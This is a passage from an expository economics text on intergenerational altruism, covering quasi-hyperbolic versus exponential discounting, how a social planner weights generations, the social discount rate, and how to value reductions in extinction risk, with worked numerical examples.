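Changing γ changes both β and δ, a link that someone choosing β and δ directly would not see. Galperti and Strulovici suggest that γ may reflect how vividly generation 0 imagines its descendants' well-being, and that dramatic images of climate change could raise it. In the example, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises β from 0.33 to 0.375 and δ from 0.9 to 0.96. As a result, the weight on generation 10 more than doubles, from 0.116 to 0.249.

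Hayashi (2003) and Olea and Strzalecki (2014) gave earlier axioms for quasi-hyperbolic discounting by one person who cares only about consumption utility in each period. Their axioms require stationarity from period 1 onward but not between periods 0 and 1. Galperti and Strulovici find it unclear why the step from period 0 to period 1 should be special if the person views consumption in the same way in every period. They add that Olea and Strzalecki need a separate axiom to keep β from exceeding 1, whereas direct altruism implies that β is less than 1. The objection is stronger for one person's successive selves than for generations. A grandmother who cares only about consumption has an obvious reason to treat the first step differently, since generation 0 is herself and later generations are other people.

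Axiom 10 is also doubtful as a description of behaviour. Galperti and Strulovici report an analysis by Echenique and colleagues (2016) of 97 people's choices about payments over time. About half violated separability between periods, and only about a third were consistent with either exponential or quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The participants were choosing for themselves over short periods and may treat their descendants differently, but the finding is a reason to take the general formula seriously as well as the linear case.

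### Exponential discounting as a limit

No choice of α and γ gives exponential discounting exactly, but shrinking α towards zero while holding αγ constant gets arbitrarily close. With α = 0.01 and γ = 90, the grandmother puts a weight of 0.9 on her son's well-being and 0.009 on her granddaughter's. Then β is about 0.99, δ is 0.91, and the first three weights on consumption utility are 0.9, 0.819 and 0.745. Exponential discounting with δ = 0.9 gives weights of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. In the limit, β reaches 1 and direct concern for everyone beyond the son disappears.

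In the linear formula, β is below 1 whenever a generation cares directly about all its descendants. Galperti and Strulovici reverse Phelps and Pollak's ranking of the two models on this basis. A separability condition that coincides with Axiom 10 helps make Koopmans's model exponential, so the two formulas differ only in which stationarity axiom they satisfy.

Deeper altruism, in Galperti and Strulovici's sense, is not necessarily more generous. For example, an exponential discounter gives every later generation's consumption utility three times as much weight as someone with β = 1/3 does, if both have δ = 0.9.

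### How appealing the axioms are

Ivanov (2021), in *A Comment on Galperti and Strulovici (2017)*, argues that two of Galperti and Strulovici's axioms are less appealing than they seem, both as ethical principles and as descriptions of people, and concludes that their challenge to dynamic consistency (time consistency) is less convincing than it first appears. The abstract does not name the two axioms. Galperti and Strulovici present separability and altruism stationarity as their substantive axioms, and reasonable preferences that violate each are not hard to find.

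Galperti and Strulovici defend separability as a form of neutrality between generations. They also observe that people debating greenhouse gases in public often stress the interests of many generations but do not usually consider complicated dependence among them. But suppose the grandmother dislikes any decline in well-being from one generation to the next and, other things equal, favours closer descendants. She must choose between giving her son 10 and her granddaughter 12, or the reverse. If everyone later will have 12, she gives her son 10, because then nobody is worse off than their parent. If everyone later will have 10, one decline is unavoidable, so she gives her son 12. Her choice between the first two generations therefore depends on the well-being of later ones, contrary to Axiom 6. Her concern is close to what many people mean by sustainability, and its absence from one public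 debate is weak evidence that they would reject it.

The defence of altruism stationarity is that a generation should care about its descendants in a coherent way. Suppose a grandmother puts a weight of 0.3 each on the well-being of her son and granddaughter, whom she will know, and 0.03 on that of each of the next few generations. Her son is indifferent between two streams. In the first, her granddaughter's well-being is higher by 1 than in the second, and her great-granddaughter's is lower by 5. The grandmother prefers the first stream, since 0.3 × 1 − 0.03 × 5 = +0.15. Without her son, both girls would be one generation closer to her, and she would prefer the second, since 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −1.2. These preferences violate Axiom 8, yet she has an understandable reason for them. Her concern does not fade at a constant rate, and a constant rate is as much an assumption here as in Samuelson's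 formula.

The objections to both axioms have some force. They count against the additive formula and against the claim that direct altruism must take the form of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, but they do much less to support time consistency. The grandmother who violates Axiom 8 still cares directly about her granddaughter, so she will still disagree with a son who shares her preferences. To restore agreement, a critic would have to reject either pure altruism or the idea that people care about their grandchildren in their own right. Without Axiom 8, the remaining axioms don't imply that people care about their grandchildren in this way, since an exponential discounter satisfies them all, but the idea is still plausible.

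## Social discounting, the far future and extinction

A government needs a social discount rate, the annual rate at which it scales down future benefits, to weigh costs today against benefits that arrive decades later. Following Frank Ramsey (1928), economists usually build this rate from two parts. One allows for economic growth, because an extra dollar benefits people less when they are richer. The other, pure time preference, is a discount on utility itself, and a theory of altruism is relevant to this part. According to *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism* (Millner, 2016), a difference of 2 percentage points in pure time preference can change the recommended carbon tax roughly tenfold.

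Under the linear formula with α = 0.6, γ = 0.5 and generations 25 years apart, generation 0 discounts the next generation's consumption utility at about 4.9 percent a year, but it discounts between any two later generations at only about 0.4 percent a year. These rates describe generation 0's preferences, not necessarily what a planner acting for the whole of society should maximise.

### Two criteria for a planner

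Galperti and Strulovici compare two answers. Under one, which they call the libertarian criterion, the planner ranks policies by generation 0's well-being alone. They see no reason for the planner to overrule generation 0 unless that generation systematically misjudges what its descendants will want. They add that the criterion works better for directly altruistic people than for exponential discounters, because with direct altruism it takes direct account of every later generation's well-being.

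The criterion also describes a government that answers only to living voters. Such a government would share the voters' wish for sustainable policies but also their bias towards themselves, so it might benefit from committing to those policies in advance.

One can object that this counts future people only as far as living people care about them. The alternative is a weighted sum of every generation's well-being. With weights of 1, α, α² and so on, the sum gives the following weights on consumption utility:

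| | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From generation 0's well-being (weight 1) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| From generation 1's well-being (weight 0.6) | – | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| From generation 2's well-being (weight 0.36) | – | – | 0.36 |
| Total | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The totals are exponential weights with δ = 0.9. To see why, write W₀ for the planner's sum from generation 0 onward and W₁ for the same sum from generation 1 onward. Then W₀ = U₀ + αW₁, and the linear formula gives U₀ = u₀ + γαW₁. Together they give

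W₀ = u₀ + (1 + γ)αW₁ = u₀ + δW₁

The planner therefore keeps δ, sets β to 1 and is time consistent, even though the generations are not. Economists had often used this β = 1 criterion for quasi-hyperbolic preferences, "though with some hesitation", as Ariel Rubinstein wrote in 2003. Galperti and Strulovici justify the criterion, but only when G is linear. If G is curved, the same weights can make the planner time inconsistent.

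Adding up the well-being of exponential discounters in the same way works less well, because the planner's decisions can change as time passes. If the planner gives generation t's well-being a weight of δᵗ, that generation's consumption utility gets a weight of (1 + t)δᵗ. For δ = 0.9, the weights begin 1, 1.8 and 2.43. Suppose generation 1 could give up 1 unit of consumption utility so that generation 2 gained 0.6. Today's planner would refuse, because the weighted loss of 1.8 exceeds the weighted gain of 1.46. Once generation 1 is the present generation, the planner would approve, because the loss is 1 and the gain is 1.08.

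This contrast depends on using weights that shrink by a constant factor from the start. Suppose the planner instead gives exponential discounters' well-being the weights 1, 0.05, 0.0475 and so on, falling by 5 percent at each step after generation 1. The weights on consumption utility are then 1, 0.95 and 0.9025, and the planner is time-consistent. Similar adjustments make planners time-consistent for quasi-hyperbolic generations, and these planners' discount factors are above δ. So time consistency alone does not make δ the right discount factor for society.

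### Counting past generations

The planner's sum starts with generation 0, although earlier generations also cared about their descendants. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, includes the earlier generations' well-being and finds that altruism then does not affect the social ranking when population growth is constant.

Suppose people put a weight of 0.3 on their children's consumption utility and none on anyone else's, and the planner counts everyone's well-being equally. With only a parent and a child, the planner's total is u₀ + 1.3u₁, so altruism favours the child. Now add a grandparent, generation −1, who cares about the parent in the same way. The total becomes u₋₁ + 1.3u₀ + 1.3u₁. The parent and child now count equally, as they would if nobody were altruistic. (Eden writes β for the weight of 0.3. It is unrelated to the β in quasi-hyperbolic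 discounting.)

The general result allows for any number of generations, for concern about ancestors, and for a planner who discounts later generations' well-being at a rate ρ per generation. Population size can vary, provided that parents' concern for each child does not depend on how many children they have. If their concern does depend on this, the result requires constant population growth.

Actual population growth has not been constant, so Eden uses historical figures and projections to estimate how much this matters. If the planner does not discount well-being, ignoring altruism changes the social discount rate by at most 0.01 percentage points a year over the next thousand years. Even if the planner discounts well-being at 10 percent a year, the error is at most about 0.15 points. Leaving out past generations increases the effect of altruism in the short run, by about 0.25 points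 a year over a 25-year horizon if the planner does not discount, but hardly changes it in the long run.

It is debatable whether the wishes of the dead should count. Eden argues that they must count if well-being consists in getting what one wants. If it consists in experiences, nothing that happens now can affect a dead person's well-being. But people enjoy believing their children will do well, and a planner who could commit to a plan would take this into account and then stick to the plan. A norm of respecting past people's wishes could have the same benefit.

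Ronald Dworkin and others objected to counting altruism at all, arguing that this counts the same consumption twice, once for the person who consumes and again for those who care about that person. Debraj Ray replies that parents' pleasure in their children's happiness is as much a part of their welfare as any other pleasure. Where Eden's result holds, this dispute does not affect the ranking.

It does not hold for Galperti and Strulovici's planner, however. As one looks further back, the planner's weight on a generation's well-being grows by a factor of 1 + ρ at each step, while that generation's concern for today's consumption shrinks by δ. The total influence of past generations is finite only if

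δ(1 + ρ) < 1

If the weights are αᵗ, then 1 + ρ = 1/α, and the left-hand side is δ/α = 1 + γ, which is always above 1. In the example it is 1.5, so each generation contributes 1.5 times as much as the generation after it, and the sum over an endless past is infinite.

The planner therefore needs a first generation to start from. Eden shows that for exponential discounters, the long-run social discount rate depends only on people's altruism, not on ρ, when the condition fails in this way. Similarly, a planner here with weights of 0.6ᵗ would give generation 10's consumption utility a weight of 0.006 if people were selfish, but altruism raises this to 0.349. Altruism therefore makes no difference to a planner who is more patient than the people being counted, but it can be decisive for one who is less patient.

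### When people's preferences differ

In the models so far, all generations have the same preferences. Millner instead assumes that each generation contains several types of people, who differ in how much they care about the future. The mix of types stays the same over time. Everyone values future society by averaging its members' well-being, and judges each member's well-being by that member's own preferences.

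In the simplest version, people care directly only about the next generation. Suppose half put a weight of 0.9 on its average well-being and half put a weight of 0.5 on it. If everyone used 0.9, their weights on the consumption utility of successive generations, starting with their own, would be 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. In the mixed society, the more altruistic people's weights are 1, 0.9, 0.63 and 0.441, because the average weight of 0.7 applies at every step after the first. The less altruistic people's weights are 1, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.245. Indirect altruism gives exponential discounting when people are alike, but here it gives quasi-hyperbolic weights. Only the less altruistic half is present-biased, although Millner describes the whole population that way. For the more altruistic half, β is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so their bias is towards the future.

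When people differ in how altruistic they are, direct altruism no longer gives quasi-hyperbolic weights. Suppose everyone has γ = 0.5, but half have α = 0.6 and half have α = 0.5. In a population of only one type, δ would be 0.9 for the first type and 0.75 for the second. In the mixed population, the more altruistic people's weights on generations 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.3, 0.263 and 0.226. The second weight is 0.875 times the first and the third is 0.861 times the second, whereas quasi-hyperbolic discounting requires the ratio between successive future generations' weights to be constant. For both types, this ratio eventually approaches 0.838.

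Millner proves this agreement generally, as long as preferences are well behaved. The further ahead people look, the more their concern passes through the same mixture of other people's preferences, until the mixture determines the discount rate. The result covers only how fast the weights shrink. In the simple example, the more altruistic people give every future generation 1.8 times as much weight as the others do, so the two groups could still disagree about how much to spend on the distant future.

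Millner later applied the idea to experts and planners. In a draft, *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, experts may also disagree about how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people and still agree on the long-run social discount rate. As each expert's weight on the others' views becomes very small, the agreed rate of pure time preference approaches the lowest rate that any of them would choose alone. The published version, *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (Millner, 2020), concerns planners who accept that their own moral views may change. Jaakkola and Millner (2022) use the same approach in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* and find that it greatly reduces disagreements about the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more ton.

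### Do future people need anyone to care about them?

Each of these approaches gets its discount rate from somebody's attitudes, but Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, argue that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. In their example, someone who could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences, should save the two. They accept discounting money, because people will probably be richer in the future, but not joy or suffering.

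On this view, a planner is wrong to give generation 5's well-being a weight of 0.08 (0.6⁵) because generation 0's concern fades at that rate. The grandmother may care more about her son than about a distant descendant, but that does not make the descendant's pain less bad. This is a persuasive objection to using α in a planner's weights, but not to the theory as an account of what the grandmother prefers.

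Partiality may still have a place in public decisions. Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* considers whether a generation may discount later ones because it has special moral reasons to favour those closest to it. He argues that the apparent limitations of this idea largely disappear when the decision concerns the global community as a whole. If he is right, Greaves and colleagues' torture example does not settle the matter, because the person choosing has no special tie to the strangers involved.

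### Putting a price on extinction

Galperti and Strulovici's model cannot measure how bad extinction would be. It has an endless sequence of generations and no risk, and Galperti and Strulovici leave uncertain consumption to future work. The model also omits population size, so a plague that halved the population but left each survivor's consumption unchanged would not alter the consumption stream.

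A less obvious obstacle is that the utility scale has no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every generation's consumption utility does not change how generation 0 ranks endless streams, because they all gain the same amount. But if some streams stop early, the longer ones gain more, so the ranking can change.

A calculation becomes possible if we also assume that people and planners maximise expected utility, weighting each outcome's value by its probability, and that a generation that never exists has a consumption utility of 0. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, also set the value of extinction at 0, but for them this is only a choice of scale, because extinction is already among the outcomes that their decision-makers compare. Here it is a substantive claim that a generation with a consumption utility of 0 is neither better nor worse than no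 generation.

The following figures are inferred from the linear formula with these additions and do not appear in Galperti and Strulovici's article. Suppose every generation has a consumption utility of 1 and humanity can go extinct only right after generation 0. If humanity survives, with β = 1/3 and δ = 0.9, all later generations together are worth βδ/(1 − δ) = 3 to generation 0 and δ/(1 − δ) = 9 to the β = 1 planner. Lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.03 to generation 0 and 0.09 to the planner, so generation 0 would give up at most 3 percent of its own consumption utility for that reduction.

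Both valuations depend mainly on the near future. With 25-year generations, more than half of the value comes from the next 175 years, and only about 1.5 percent from anything more than a thousand years away.

Greaves and colleagues suppose that humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of surviving for a billion years, which gives an expected 40,000 generations of 25 years each. Without discounting, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk would then be worth 400, more than four thousand times the planner's figure. The choice of discount factor matters far more here than the choice between generation 0's criterion and the planner's.

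The zero point matters too. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that extinction might not be so bad on a person-affecting view, which values making people's lives good but not creating good lives. Someone with that view would not conclude from 3 generations of lost consumption utility that the loss is worth preventing. Alexandrie and Eden show that, in standard population models, a catastrophe short of extinction can permanently reduce the number of people. If the number of good lives matters, preventing such a catastrophe can be as cost-effective as preventing extinction, but a model with one consumption level per generation cannot represent the drop in population.

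### Reading α as a survival probability

Extinction risk might itself justify some discounting. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) describes a school of thought, from Ramsey to Nicholas Stern, according to which the chance of a calamity is the only good reason to discount future utility as such. Galperti and Strulovici suggest something similar when they say one can interpret α as a survival probability used by the planner and every generation.

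Extinction risk is hard to accept as a full explanation of α. Galperti and Strulovici's formulas imply that β = 1 − α/δ, and since δ is below 1, β must be below 1 − α. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent per generation, α is 0.99 and β is below 0.01, so people would give their children's consumption utility less than a hundredth of the weight they give their own. For β to be 1/3, α must be below 2/3, which means an extinction risk of more than a third per generation. With α = 0.6, humanity would have only a 13 percent chance of lasting four more generations.

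More plausibly, α combines the chance of survival with fading concern. A 99 percent chance of survival and a concern that shrinks by a factor of about 0.606 per generation also give α = 0.6. A planner who wanted to discount only for extinction would then weight well-being by 0.99ᵗ. If the sum began with generation 0, the weights on consumption utility would start at 1, 1.29 and 1.55, and the planner would be inconsistent. If it included past generations, as Eden proposes, altruism would not affect the relative weights, because 0.9/0.99 is below 1. They would be 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on. The future would then be worth 100 generations' consumption utility if humanity got past generation 0, so removing the 1 percent risk at that point would be worth 1 generation's consumption utility instead of 0.09.

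### Does extinction risk make people less willing to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, study extinction risk as a source of impatience. In their model, each person faces a risk m of dying in any period, and humanity faces a risk M of going extinct. A selfish person treats the two risks alike and discounts by (1 − M)(1 − m). Someone who cares about a dynasty can rely on births to replace those who die. If the dynasty's size is constant, only extinction risk remains, and the discount factor is 1 − M. Unlike Galperti and Strulovici's γ and α, this discount factor cannot capture present-generation bias, because the dynasty's utility is the sum of its members' consumption utility, with no extra weight on the living.

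Galperti and Strulovici conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. The only exception they allow is for interventions that people believe will lower the risk. This exception is large, because nobody would fund a measure against extinction without expecting it to lower the risk.

Their formula supports part of the argument. Suppose again that consumption utility is 1 in every period. If humanity survives the present period, the future is worth 1/M, which is 100 when M is 1 percent and 10 when it is 10 percent. Cutting only the present period's risk by one percentage point is worth 1 in the first case but 0.1 in the second, where humanity will probably not last long. But removing all of the present period's risk is worth M × 1/M = 1 in both cases. Lasting reductions are worth much more. Permanently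 halving a 10 percent risk raises the expected total, including the present period, from 10 to 20. A high risk of extinction therefore weakens the case for small, temporary reductions but can leave a strong case for permanent ones.
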